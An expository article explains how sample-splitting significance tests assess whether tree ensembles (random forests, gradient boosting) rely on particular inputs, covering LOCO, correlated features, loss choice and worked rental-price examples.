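# Significance tests for the inputs of black-box tree ensembles: how sample splitting works and what the results say about model reliance

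## What are tree ensembles and significance tests?

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which is a short series of yes/no questions about a case. These models work on tables in which each row is a case (a loan applicant, a patient, a flat), one column holds the outcome to predict, and the others hold the inputs, also called features, variables or covariates. Ensembles predict well, but a fitted one may contain thousands of questions, and nobody can tell by reading them which inputs the predictions need. A significance test is a statistical procedure for judging whether a pattern in data is larger than chance would readily produce. To test an input, statisticians train models on one part of a dataset, use the other part to compare predictions made with and without that input, and report the result as a p-value.

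The main rivals to tree ensembles are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on large collections of mostly synthetic tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that open foundation models matched or beat the other models on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, while trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger datasets and on grouped data. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, ran untuned models on 1,815 smaller datasets and found a near three-way tie, with boosted trees best on 31.6% of them. Trees also remain in use because they are fast. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, timed CatBoost, a popular boosting library, at 1.2 milliseconds on one processor core. The fastest foundation model they tried took 151 milliseconds on a graphics card, though it was more accurate than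 CatBoost.

### From one tree to many

Suppose a letting agency wants to predict monthly rents from floor area, distance to the nearest station and year of construction. A tree with three splits could look like this:

- Is the floor area under 60 square metres?
  - If yes: is the station within 1 kilometre? Yes, 900 euros. No, 700 euros.
  - If no: does the building date from after 2000? Yes, 1,500 euros. No, 1,200 euros.

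A flat of 75 square metres, built in 1985 and 3 kilometres from a station, follows the "no" branch twice, and the tree predicts a rent of 1,200 euros. The tree doesn't use the distance from the station for this flat, though it would for a flat of 50 square metres. The four end points are called leaves, and the number in each leaf is the average rent of the training flats that reached it.

To grow a tree, an algorithm tries every input and every threshold and keeps the split that reduces the squared error most. If a split sends n_L cases to the left and n_R to the right, with average outcomes ȳ_L and ȳ_R, the total squared error falls by

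(n_L × n_R) / (n_L + n_R) × (ȳ_L − ȳ_R)².

The search then starts again inside each of the two groups. This quantity can never be negative, which will matter below.

Single trees are crude, and there are two standard ways of combining them. One is the random forest, introduced in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001). The algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of cases drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the cases. At every split, it considers only a few randomly chosen inputs. The trees then vote, or the forest averages their predictions if the outcome is numerical. On the Letters dataset, which has 16 inputs and 26 classes, individual trees misclassified 19.8% of the cases left out of their training samples, while a forest of 100 trees misclassified 3.5% of a separate test set. Breiman explained the improvement by how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly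 their errors are correlated. He also proved that a forest's error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so extra trees do no harm.

Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out in general form, builds its trees in sequence. It starts from one number for every flat, say the average rent of 1,100 euros. A flat that really costs 1,300 euros then has an error, or residual, of 200. The first tree predicts the residuals, and this flat might land in a leaf where they average 150. The algorithm adds only a fraction of that amount, the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 the prediction moves up by 15 euros to 1,115, and the residual shrinks to 185. The second tree predicts the new residuals, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds:

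new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × new tree.

For penalties other than squared error the trees fit the slope of the penalty instead of the plain residual, hence "gradient".

Boosting works better with a small learning rate. Friedman simulated 5,000 cases with ten inputs and measured error on a scale where the best constant guess scores 1. With a learning rate of 1, the lowest error was 0.48, after 15 trees, and adding more trees raised the error. With a rate of 0.125, the lowest error was 0.32, after 146 trees. A boosted model, unlike a forest, can therefore have too many trees.

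### Loss and risk

Error is measured with a loss, which is the penalty for a single prediction. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is squared loss, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If a rent is 1,300 euros and the model predicts 1,200, the loss is 10,000. For classes, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. The loss is 0.22 if the model gave the right class a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

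The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole population of cases. Nobody can observe it directly, because the population includes cases nobody has collected, but the average loss on a sample estimates it. How good the estimate is depends on where the sample came from.

How good a model looks can depend on the loss used to measure it. In Friedman's simulation for a two-class outcome, with a learning rate of 1, a loss equivalent to cross-entropy was lowest after 20 trees, but the share of misclassified cases kept falling until tree 436. The extra trees made the predicted probabilities worse without moving many of them across the threshold between the classes. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, warn that the choice of loss also matters for tests, because an input can be relevant under one loss and irrelevant under another.

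### What a significance test does

In *Statistical Significance Tests* (1982), a paper for medical readers, the statistician David Cox gives an example in which 100 patients each try a drug and a placebo, and 60 prefer the drug. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that in the long run half of all patients would prefer the drug. If that were true, the count would behave like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The probability of 60 or more heads is about 0.029, and including equally extreme results in the other direction, 40 or fewer heads, raises it to 0.057. Tests for inputs usually count one direction, because only a rise in loss without the input is evidence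 that the input helps.

Suppose an analyst rejects the null hypothesis whenever the one-sided p-value is 0.05 or less, which here means when 59 or more patients prefer the drug. If the drug is no better than the placebo, the analyst will still reject a little under 5% of the time. This mistake is called a Type I error. In a test of a model's inputs, it means declaring an irrelevant input significant. Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. If 60% of all patients prefer the drug, the power of this test is about 62%. If 55% do, the power is only about 24%, and raising it to 93% takes 1,000 patients.

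A large p-value is weak evidence that an effect is absent, partly because the test may have low power. With 55 preferences out of 100, the two-sided p-value is 0.37, yet Cox notes that the data are compatible with a true share anywhere from 45% to 65%. A small p-value can also accompany an unimportant effect. With 550 out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.0018, but the plausible range of 52% to 58% may be too close to half to matter to doctors.

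Cox's example is easy because the distribution follows from coin tossing. The losses of a boosted model don't follow a standard distribution, so statisticians rely on the central limit theorem. It states that the average of many independent draws from the same population is approximately normal, whatever the shape of the population, as long as the variance is finite and greater than zero. The standard deviation of the average is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the square root of the number of draws. If single values have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 400 of them has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average of 1.5 is three standard deviations from zero.

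### Why a boosted ensemble has no t-test

For one family of models, testing an input has long been routine. A linear model of rents has the form

rent = b₀ + b₁ × area + b₂ × distance + b₃ × year,

and if distance adds nothing once area and year are in the formula, then b₂ is zero. Theory supplies the distribution of the estimate of b₂ in that case. The t-test divides the estimate by its standard error, the typical size of its chance fluctuation. An estimate of −40 euros per kilometre with a standard error of 16 gives −2.5, and in a large sample a two-sided p-value of about 0.01.

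A boosted ensemble has no counterpart to b₂, no single number that is zero exactly when distance is irrelevant. Friedman lists a tree's parameters as the inputs it splits on, the split points and the leaf averages. The boosted models of Tanna and colleagues had 300 trees with up to six levels of splits, which allows 18,900 splits and 19,200 leaf values. Distance might appear in hundreds of those splits, and each leaf value depends jointly on every input along the path that leads to it. The algorithm also chose the splits by searching the data, so the textbook distribution would be wrong even for one leaf value. Dai and colleagues describe the same two difficulties for neural networks, where a parameter may apply to many inputs at once and the distribution of the estimates is hard to derive.

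Common importance scores for ensembles, such as gain, permutation importance and SHAP, do not need the missing parameter, but *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) notes that such scores typically come without p-values. Every model makes predictions, however, so a test can use the losses on those predictions.

### Why the comparison needs unseen cases

A flexible model can lower its training loss by using an input that is pure noise. Fitting the ensemble with and without an input and comparing the two training losses therefore doesn't show whether the input helps prediction.

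The formula for the value of a split shows why. The reduction in squared error is zero only if the two groups have exactly the same average outcome, and with real numbers they almost never do. Suppose the rents of 100 flats vary at random around one common average, and we add a column of random numbers. If we predict the overall average for every flat, the expected squared error on these flats is 0.99 times the variance of rents. Splitting them into two halves of 50, at a point in the random column fixed in advance, lowers this to 0.98. On new flats, the same split raises the expected squared error by the same amount, from 1.01 to 1.02 times the variance, because each leaf average now rests on 50 flats instead of 100.

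A real algorithm tries all 99 cuts and keeps the best, which makes the apparent improvement several times larger than it would be with a cut fixed in advance. Cox describes how an analyst can make the same error. The analyst looks at eight subgroups of patients and finds one with a p-value of 0.05. A rough correction multiplies that value by eight, and the resulting 0.4 is no real evidence of an effect. A boosted ensemble makes this kind of selection at every split of every tree. *A Robust Hypothesis Test for Tree Ensemble Pruning* (2023) argues that even an ensemble that already matches the true relation perfectly will keep training unless some added restraint stops it.

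A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data at the expense of new cases. In the extreme case, it memorises the training data. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course page, observes that a lookup table would be enough if every future case were already in the training data. A full model, which has all the inputs, can fit more chance patterns than a reduced model, which lacks the input under test, because at each split in a tree it has all the reduced model's options plus splits on the extra input. Comparing the two on their own training data therefore favours the full model even when the extra input is worthless.

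Holding data back removes this advantage. The analyst randomly divides the cases into a training part and a test part and fits both models on the training part alone. The test cases did not influence any split or leaf value, so chance patterns in the training part do not help predict them. Once the models are fixed, each model's losses on the test cases are independent draws from one population. Their average is an unbiased estimate of that model's risk, and the central limit theorem can apply to it.

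Splitting a sample for this purpose is older than boosting. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, traces it back at least to a note that Cox published in 1975. Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, retells the note's argument. Cox imagined several populations, at most one of which has a mean above zero. The analyst uses the first portion of each sample to pick the most promising population and the second portion to test that population alone, with no correction for having picked it. This loses some power. In one of Cox's cases, there are two populations, and one has a mean four standard errors above zero. When 40% of the data was used for the choice, the method picked the right population and found it significant at the 1% level with probability 0.75, compared with 0.92 for a test on all the data, corrected for the selection. Cox judged the loss of power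 modest for a method that lets the analyst choose the hypothesis in any way.

A test for tree ensembles needs that freedom because nobody has a formula that corrects for the millions of comparisons inside a boosting run. To find out whether distance to the station matters, the agency fits one ensemble with all three inputs and another without distance, both on the training part. It then uses both models to predict the rents of, say, 1,000 flats from the test part. For each flat, it subtracts the loss of the model with distance from the loss of the model without it, so a positive difference means that distance helped for that flat. If the average difference is clearly above zero relative to the chance variation in the differences, the agency has evidence that distance improves the prediction of rents.

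## What does it mean for a model to rely on an input?

Saying that a model relies on an input can mean three things. It can mean that one fitted model uses the input and predicts worse without its true values, that the training procedure produces worse models without the input, or that the best possible predictor, which is unknown in practice, would be less accurate without it.

The answers can differ for the same input. Suppose the letting agency's table contains the floor area twice, as X₁ in square metres and as X₂ in square feet, and that rents depend only on floor area and chance. For every split on X₁, there is a split on X₂ that divides the flats in the same way, so the two always tie. If the software breaks ties by choosing the first column, the fitted ensemble splits only on X₁.

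The predictions of this ensemble depend entirely on X₁. Setting X₁ to the same number for every flat gives all flats the same predicted rent, whereas doing this to X₂ changes nothing. But the training procedure doesn't need X₁, because without that column the algorithm makes equivalent splits on X₂ and arrives at the same predictions. The best possible predictor doesn't need X₁ either, since it can use X₂. An analyst who removes one column at a time and retrains will therefore find neither necessary, even though the model uses only floor area.

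### Importance to an algorithm and intrinsic importance

In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) distinguish how much a given algorithm uses an input from the input's intrinsic importance, which is its predictive potential in the population. They make this distinction because a highly predictive input can play a minimal role in a given algorithm.

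Their definition of intrinsic importance mentions no algorithm. Let V(f) measure how well a function f predicts in the population, for example by the share of the outcome's variance that it explains. Let f₀ be the function with the highest V among all functions of all the inputs, and let f₀,ₛ be the best among the functions that ignore a chosen input or group of inputs s. The importance of s is

ψₛ = V(f₀) − V(f₀,ₛ).

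This is the "oracle" predictiveness lost by excluding s, so called because only an oracle would know f₀. It can't be negative, because every function that ignores s was also a candidate for f₀.

An ensemble can miss an input that is intrinsically important. In a small example, two independent inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The best predictor makes no mistakes with both inputs, but with only one it can do no better than guess 0.5 every time, for a squared error of 0.25. A boosted ensemble whose trees each have a single split can only add an effect of one input to an effect of the other, and no such sum beats the constant guess of 0.5. Retraining this ensemble without one of the inputs therefore doesn't increase its error, even though the best predictor needs both. The opposite mismatch is also common. An overfitted ensemble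 may split on a column of random numbers, which the best predictor would ignore.

The losses on a test part are most directly evidence about the fitted models. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the risk of a fitted model from the risk of a training algorithm, which is the average risk of the models it would produce over all the training sets of size n that the analyst might have drawn. They prove that a test that can only run the algorithm and observe the results has very limited power to evaluate the algorithm's risk, unless the data contain many times n cases. The same limit applies to comparing two algorithms. Assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes in the training data barely alter its predictions, doesn't help unless the stability is so strong that the fitted models are essentially not random.

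Judging a fitted model is much easier. If the agency has 10,000 flats and trains on 8,000 of them, it can use the other 2,000 to show that one fitted ensemble without distance predicts worse than another with it. Without further assumptions, it can't use them to show that the same would hold on average for ensembles trained on other samples of 8,000 flats.

Dai and colleagues want to draw conclusions about the best possible predictors, so they assume that, as the training data grow, the gap in risk between the two fitted models approaches the gap between the two best predictors fast enough. The single-split trees above violate this assumption no matter how much data they are trained on. A p-value from a retrained ensemble is therefore evidence about intrinsic importance only to the extent that the ensemble can learn the true relation.

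Researchers disagree about whether tests that retrain are about models at all. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, quote Christoph Molnar's view that retraining shifts the interpretation from a single model to the learner and how it reacts to changes in the inputs. They accept this as a practical point, but they regard fitted models as stand-ins for the process that generated the data, so they want analysts to choose a population quantity first and then decide whether to estimate it by retraining. That order suits a scientist who asks what determines rents, but it suits an auditor less well, because the auditor has to answer for one ensemble. In the example of the two floor areas, a correct answer about the population would leave out that this ensemble uses only the first column.

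### Four null hypotheses

Each test starts from a precise version of the claim that an input doesn't matter. In the table below, X stands for all the inputs, X_S for the input or inputs under test, and X₋S for the rest. L is the loss, R is the risk, and f is a fitted model. The best possible predictor is f* with all the inputs and g* without X_S.

| Null hypothesis | Formal statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
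| No loss from masking | median of L(f(X with X_S masked), Y) − L(f(X), Y) ≤ 0 | one fitted model |
| Risk invariance | R(g*) − R(f*) = 0 | the best predictors under the loss L |
| Conditional mean independence | E(Y given X) = E(Y given X₋S) | the average outcome |
| Conditional independence | distribution of Y given X = distribution of Y given X₋S | the whole distribution of the outcome |

The masking hypothesis comes from Giesecke and colleagues, who replace an input's value with a reference value, such as its average, and query the fitted model f again without retraining it. The risk invariance hypothesis comes from Dai and colleagues, who also represent removing inputs as replacing them with a constant, but do so before training, so that g* is the best function for the altered data.

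Conditional independence is the strongest of the three hypotheses about the population. Dai and colleagues state in a lemma that it implies risk invariance for any loss. This is because the best prediction for a case depends only on how the outcome is distributed among cases with the same inputs. If X_S doesn't change that distribution, a predictor without X_S can make the same predictions as f*, so the risks are equal.

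Whether the converse holds depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the two hypotheses are equivalent by the lemma. The extra risk R(g*) − R(f*) is then the information X_S adds about Y once X₋S is known, which is zero only if the two distributions in the last row of the table are the same. Under squared loss, risk invariance is the weaker hypothesis. The best predictor is the average outcome given the inputs, and the extra risk is the mean squared difference between the averages with and without X_S. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that this is zero exactly when conditional mean independence holds.

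An input can satisfy conditional mean independence without being conditionally independent of the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a case in which Y is normal with mean X₁ and variance X₂. Similarly, old and new buildings might have the same average rent for a given floor area, but with a wider spread among the old ones. The year of construction then would not reduce squared error, but it would help predict the range of likely rents. The two conditions are equivalent if the noise is independent of the inputs. They are also equivalent for yes/no outcomes, because the average is then the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

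The masking hypothesis does not fit into this order, because it neither implies nor follows from any of the three population hypotheses. In the duplicated floor area example, it is false for X₁ even though all three population hypotheses are true. For the single-split trees, it can be true even though all three are false.

### The same input under two losses

The agency might also want to predict whether applicants will pay their rent on time. Suppose that, among applicants with the same values for every other input, half have a guarantor. Those with a guarantor pay on time with probability 90%, and the others with probability 70%. Someone who doesn't know which applicants have a guarantor can do no better than predict 80% for all of them.

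To classify as many applicants correctly as possible, the best rule is to predict whichever class has a probability above one half, as Williamson and colleagues note. Since 90%, 70% and 80% all exceed one half, this rule predicts "on time" for everyone, with or without the guarantor column, and its accuracy is 80% either way. Risk invariance therefore holds for misclassification error, and there is no difference for a test based on that loss to detect.

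Cross-entropy risk, by contrast, falls from 0.500 when the predictor gives every applicant 80% to 0.468 when it can tell the two groups apart. Squared error on the probabilities also falls, from 0.16 to 0.15. This example contradicts Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who list accuracy among the measures under which an input scores zero only if it is conditionally independent of the outcome.

Both answers are correct. The guarantor column is useless to an agency that only wants to know which outcome is more likely, but an agency that turns away applicants whose probability is below 75% needs it, because without the column the agency would accept everyone. A test result therefore has to be interpreted in terms of the loss used. Rejecting risk invariance under any one loss also means rejecting conditional independence, but a large p-value under accuracy leaves open whether the input changes the probabilities.

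### When the copy is imperfect

Exact copies are easy to find, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that the analyst has already filtered out repeated inputs or kept one to represent the rest. Near-copies are harder to avoid. For example, the number of rooms partly repeats the floor area.

The usual measure of what a removal costs is LOCO, which stands for "leave one covariate out". It is the rise in risk when a predictor has to do without an input. Take a linear model Y = βX₁ + noise, in which X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and have correlation ρ. The best guess of X₁ from X₂ is ρX₂, and the error of this guess has variance 1 − ρ². A predictor without X₁ can at best put βρX₂ in the place of βX₁, which raises its squared error by

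LOCO(X₁) = β² × (1 − ρ²).

The formula for X₁ stays the same if X₂ has its own effect on Y. The table uses β = 1. Its last column gives the approximate number of test cases that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs for 80% power, if the noise has variance 1 and the test compares the best possible predictors. Fitted ensembles predict less accurately, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparison with one another.

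| Correlation ρ | LOCO of X₁ | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The effect of X₁ on the outcome is the same in every row. What shrinks is the part of X₁ that X₂ can't replace.

The decline comes from retraining. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) contrasts LOCO with shuffling an input's values without retraining the model. The rise in error from shuffling depends on the input's coefficient, not on its correlation with the other inputs. In the example, shuffling X₁ in the model βX₁ raises the squared error by 2β² for any ρ.

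Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, treat the effect of correlation on LOCO as a bias. In a later paper, *Feature Importance* (2023), they call it correlation distortion. They agree that a score of zero is technically correct for a perfectly correlated input, since dropping the input doesn't increase prediction error. But they worry that a user may take the score to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on X₁, when its coefficient β could be large. They think β² is the natural measure of importance in a linear model, though they concede that this is debatable.

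They offer two main corrections. Normalised LOCO divides the score by the variance of X₁ that the other inputs leave unexplained. In the example this variance is 1 − ρ², so the normalised score is β² again. The correction makes scores easier to compare, but it barely changes a significance test. The ratio is zero exactly when its numerator is zero, so the null hypothesis is the same, and dividing the average loss difference by a number divides its standard error by the same number. If X₁ is an exact copy of another input, the ratio is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

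Decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would have if X₁ kept its distribution and its effect on the outcome but were independent of the other inputs. Estimating it requires predictions for combinations of inputs that the data hardly contain, such as a flat of 25 square metres with six rooms, and an ensemble has no basis for these predictions. In the 2021 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman tried to estimate it with random forests on four simulated problems with 10,000 cases each. Their confidence intervals contained the true value in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of 100 runs. They also tried a cruder remedy, dropping every other input whose correlation with X₁ exceeded 0.5 before measuring X₁'s importance, and found it unreliable.

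Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests also underestimated the normalised score in a linear simulation with 21 inputs, and that the underestimation worsened as the correlation rose. They therefore fitted a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals. In their 2023 paper, they call removing correlation a Faustian bargain because it exchanges one bias for another, but they conclude by recommending the normalised version.

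Whether LOCO needs correcting depends on what the score is for. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, using house prices as an example. Surface area and number of rooms overlap, so someone who wants to measure unique contributions should discount both. The neighbourhood adds information that the other two lack, so it may deserve more weight. Du and colleagues likewise consider LOCO the right measure for choosing which inputs to collect or keep, but they want a different measure for explaining how a signal reaches the predictions, for instance when an analyst is looking for inputs that act as proxies.

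The method of Du and colleagues transforms the inputs into independent components, measures the importance of each component, and assigns that importance back to the inputs that vary with it. Two identical inputs with coefficients β₁ and β₂ each receive the full score of (β₁ + β₂)² times their common variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that such scores can inflate the importance of irrelevant inputs and lead to many false discoveries. Du and colleagues also warn against reading a high score as a sign that an input is indispensable. In the agency's table, the column in square feet would get the full score even though the ensemble never splits on it.

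For significance tests, the case against correcting for correlation seems stronger. An agency that asks whether it can stop collecting X₁ wants the uncorrected answer. If it asks about the separate effect of X₁ instead, it has little or no data to go on, since flats in which X₁ and X₂ disagree are rare when ρ is 0.99 and don't exist when ρ is 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman make the same point about decorrelated LOCO, saying that its confidence interval should be infinitely long when the inputs are perfectly correlated.

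### Testing correlated inputs together

A simpler remedy is to keep LOCO but remove correlated inputs together. All the hypotheses in the first table allow this, because X_S can be a group of inputs. If the agency deletes both floor-area columns and retrains, no remaining column helps predict rent, so the best prediction is the average rent. In the linear example, the squared error then rises by β² whatever the correlation. The group test needs about 40 test cases in every row of the second table, including the last.

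If both inputs have effects, so that Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise, the importance of the pair is

LOCO(X₁, X₂) = β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂.

For exact copies, this equals (β₁ + β₂)², while each input on its own scores zero. A group's importance can therefore be far larger than the sum of its members' scores.

In an example with moderate correlations, Dai and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with five inputs. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome was 0.02 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃) plus noise. A LOCO test of each input separately gave p-values of 0.13, 0.79 and 0.18 for the three that affected the outcome. Their own test of the three as a group gave 0.003. This was a single dataset, and the two tests differ in more than the grouping, for example in the loss. But a difference in this direction is expected in theory, because with these correlations, removing all three inputs increases a linear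 predictor's squared error between six and eight times as much as removing any one of them.

To choose the inputs in a group, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the input of interest, repeatedly adding the input that correlates most strongly with the group so far, and plotting LOCO at each step until all the inputs are included. In a simulation where three inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.95, the distortion lessened as the group grew. The population value of LOCO never falls as the group grows, because leaving out more inputs can't improve the best possible predictor. An analyst who keeps adding inputs will eventually include one that matters, so the agency should fix its groups before it looks at any test losses. It can base them on what the columns mean or on their correlations in the training part.

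A significant group contains information that the remaining inputs lack, but the test doesn't show which input in the group supplies it. More rent data couldn't settle this for the two floor areas, because both columns hold the same information. The agency would have to inspect the fitted ensemble's splits, or mask one column at a time, to learn that its predictions come from the square metres.

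## How is a sample-splitting test built?

The basic test compares two fitted ensembles on cases that played no part in training either of them. To test an input, or a group of inputs S, the analyst takes five steps:

1. Randomly divide the data into a training part of n cases and a test part of m cases.
2. On the training part, fit a full model f̂ with all the inputs and a reduced model ĝ without S.
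3. For each test case i, compute the loss difference Dᵢ = L(ĝ(Xᵢ), Yᵢ) − L(f̂(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).
4. Divide the mean difference D̄ by its standard error. With s for the standard deviation of the m differences, this gives z = D̄ / (s/√m).
5. Report the one-sided p-value 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Dai and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful input tends to make their statistic negative. They also add a little random noise to each difference so that the test still works when the input is irrelevant.

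### A worked example

Suppose the letting agency records rents in hundreds of euros and tests the distance to the station on m = 1,000 flats. The numbers here are invented. The full ensemble has a mean squared error of 0.50, and the loss differences have a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Then

standard error = 0.20 / √1,000 = 0.0063,

z = 0.012 / 0.0063 = 1.90, and p = 0.029.

At the 5% level, the agency rejects the hypothesis that the ensemble without distance predicts at least as well. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference is 0.012 ± 1.96 × 0.0063, or −0.0004 to 0.0244. This interval includes zero despite the rejection because it is two-sided, while the test is one-sided. The corresponding one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.0016.

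The effect is small. Leaving out distance raises the mean squared error by 2.4%, to 0.512. In terms of its square root, the typical error per flat rises by less than one euro, from 70.7 to 71.6 euros. Even at the upper end of the interval, the rise would be about 1.7 euros.

The test can detect such a small effect because both models predict the same flats. Let e be the full model's error for a flat, and let d be the full model's prediction minus the reduced model's. The reduced model's error is then e + d, and the loss difference is

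D = (e + d)² − e² = d² + 2de.

The term e² has cancelled, which removes most of the variation in rents that neither model can predict. If the errors are roughly normal, e² alone has a standard deviation of about 0.71, compared with 0.20 for D. If the agency had measured the two models' losses on separate sets of 1,000 flats, the standard error would have been about 0.032 and z only 0.4. The normal approximation can fail when the two models' predictions hardly differ, because D̄ and s both shrink towards zero.

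### Why the models can be bad

Once training is over, f̂ and ĝ are fixed functions, so the differences, like the losses themselves, are independent draws from one population. Their expected value is

θ = R(ĝ) − R(f̂),

the true gap in risk between these two fitted models. By the central limit theorem, D̄ is approximately normal around θ if the differences have a finite variance above zero. Nothing in this argument depends on how the ensembles work or how accurate they are.

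The argument depends on treating the models as given. If the whole study were repeated with a new training part each time, the differences within one study would not be independent, because an unlucky training part can make ĝ worse for every test flat at once. The test therefore concerns only the models the analyst has. If it wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for each possible training part, it also does so at most 5% of the time overall.

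How large m must be depends on the shape of the distribution of D. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation by a constant times E|D − θ|³ / (σ³√m), where σ is the true standard deviation of D. A few luxury flats with very large losses can make this bound large. The number of inputs doesn't appear directly in the bound, since each flat contributes one value of D however many columns the table has.

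### Mean or median

The test comes from Lei and colleagues (2016), who named the approach LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. They split the data into halves and compared absolute errors instead of squared ones. Their targets are the mean and median differences in error, both given the training half. They test the mean with the z statistic above, and recommend the median as more stable when errors can be extreme.

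The simplest test of the median is the sign test, which counts the cases with a positive difference. If the median is zero, this count behaves like the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, so the p-value is valid for any m, as long as exact ties have probability zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by absolute size, but it requires their distribution to be symmetric.

Testing the mean and testing the median can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dropping distance lowers the loss by 0.01 for 900 flats and raises it by 0.50 for the other 100, perhaps those without a parking space. The mean change in loss is +0.041 and the median is −0.01. A sign test would find no evidence that distance helps, even though the ensemble's total loss is lower with it. An agency that cares about total loss should therefore test the mean and check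 whether a handful of flats produced the result.

Lei and colleagues tried the median version on 200 simulated cases with 500 inputs, of which five affected the outcome. On the first half, they fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. It kept 17 inputs, including all five relevant ones. They refitted it without each of the 17 in turn, then used the second half to compute confidence intervals, which they widened to allow for 17 comparisons. The intervals for the five relevant inputs were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero.

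Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2016) worked out the theory in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*. The analyst can do almost anything with the training half, including plotting the data, removing outliers, transforming columns and choosing between models. They prove that intervals for the mean have approximately the right coverage after they limit the range of the predictions and add a little noise to keep the variance from vanishing. Intervals for the median need no such changes, and their coverage guarantee holds at any sample size. With 1,000 test cases, the 95% interval for one input's median runs from the 458th to the 542nd smallest difference.

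They also compared LOCO with a more familiar target, the coefficients of the best linear predictor. In a simulation with 50 inputs and a partly non-linear relation, the intervals for LOCO had accurate coverage even in small samples. The 95% intervals for the coefficients covered the true value only 80% to 90% of the time until the samples were larger.

In both papers the target changes with the split. Another random division of the same data would produce two other ensembles, with another θ.

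### Classification

For classes, the only change is the loss. Under cross-entropy, the difference for a case is

D = log(p_full / p_reduced),

where p_full and p_reduced are the probabilities that the two models gave to the class that occurred. The sum over the test part is a log-likelihood ratio, and Dai and colleagues describe their test with this loss as an extension of the classical likelihood-ratio test. In the classical test, however, the analyst fits and compares the models on the same data and refers the result to a chi-squared distribution. Here the models are already fixed, so the reference distribution is normal.

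The table shows the differences for the rental applicants from the earlier example, assuming that both models have learned the correct probabilities.

| Applicant | Share | Full model | Reduced model | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, paid on time | 45% | 90% | 80% | 0.118 |
| Guarantor, paid late | 5% | 10% | 20% | −0.693 |
| No guarantor, paid on time | 35% | 70% | 80% | −0.134 |
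| No guarantor, paid late | 15% | 30% | 20% | 0.405 |

The guarantor column makes the prediction worse for 40% of applicants, but the mean difference is positive, at 0.032. Since e^0.032 is about 1.03, the full model assigns about 3% more probability to the actual outcome, in the geometric mean. The standard deviation is 0.245, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 350 applicants for 80% power.

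Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which makes the test sensitive to overconfident predictions. If the reduced model gives 0.1% to a class that occurs and the full model gives it 50%, that case contributes 6.2, which raises the mean over 1,000 cases by 0.006. In their theory for this kind of loss, Williamson and colleagues require all probabilities to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, which excludes such extremes. An analyst can do the same by limiting both models' predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%, chosen before looking at the test part.

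### Details that matter for trees

Dai and colleagues replace an input with a constant before training. For tree models, this normally has the same effect as deleting the column, because no threshold can separate equal values and so the algorithm never splits on a constant.

Column subsampling is an exception. Many boosting programs train each tree on only a random selection of the columns, and random forests make a new selection at every split. If a program draws five of ten columns for each tree, a constant column is one of the five half the time, leaving four useful columns. Deleting the column avoids this.

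Two ensembles can also differ by chance because each uses random draws of rows and columns. The reduced ensemble may be slightly worse than the full one even if the deleted input is irrelevant, and a test will detect this difference if the test part is large enough. Rejecting the null hypothesis is then correct for the two fitted ensembles, but the difference comes from the random seed. Averaging several ensembles with different seeds for both the full and the reduced model makes this less likely.

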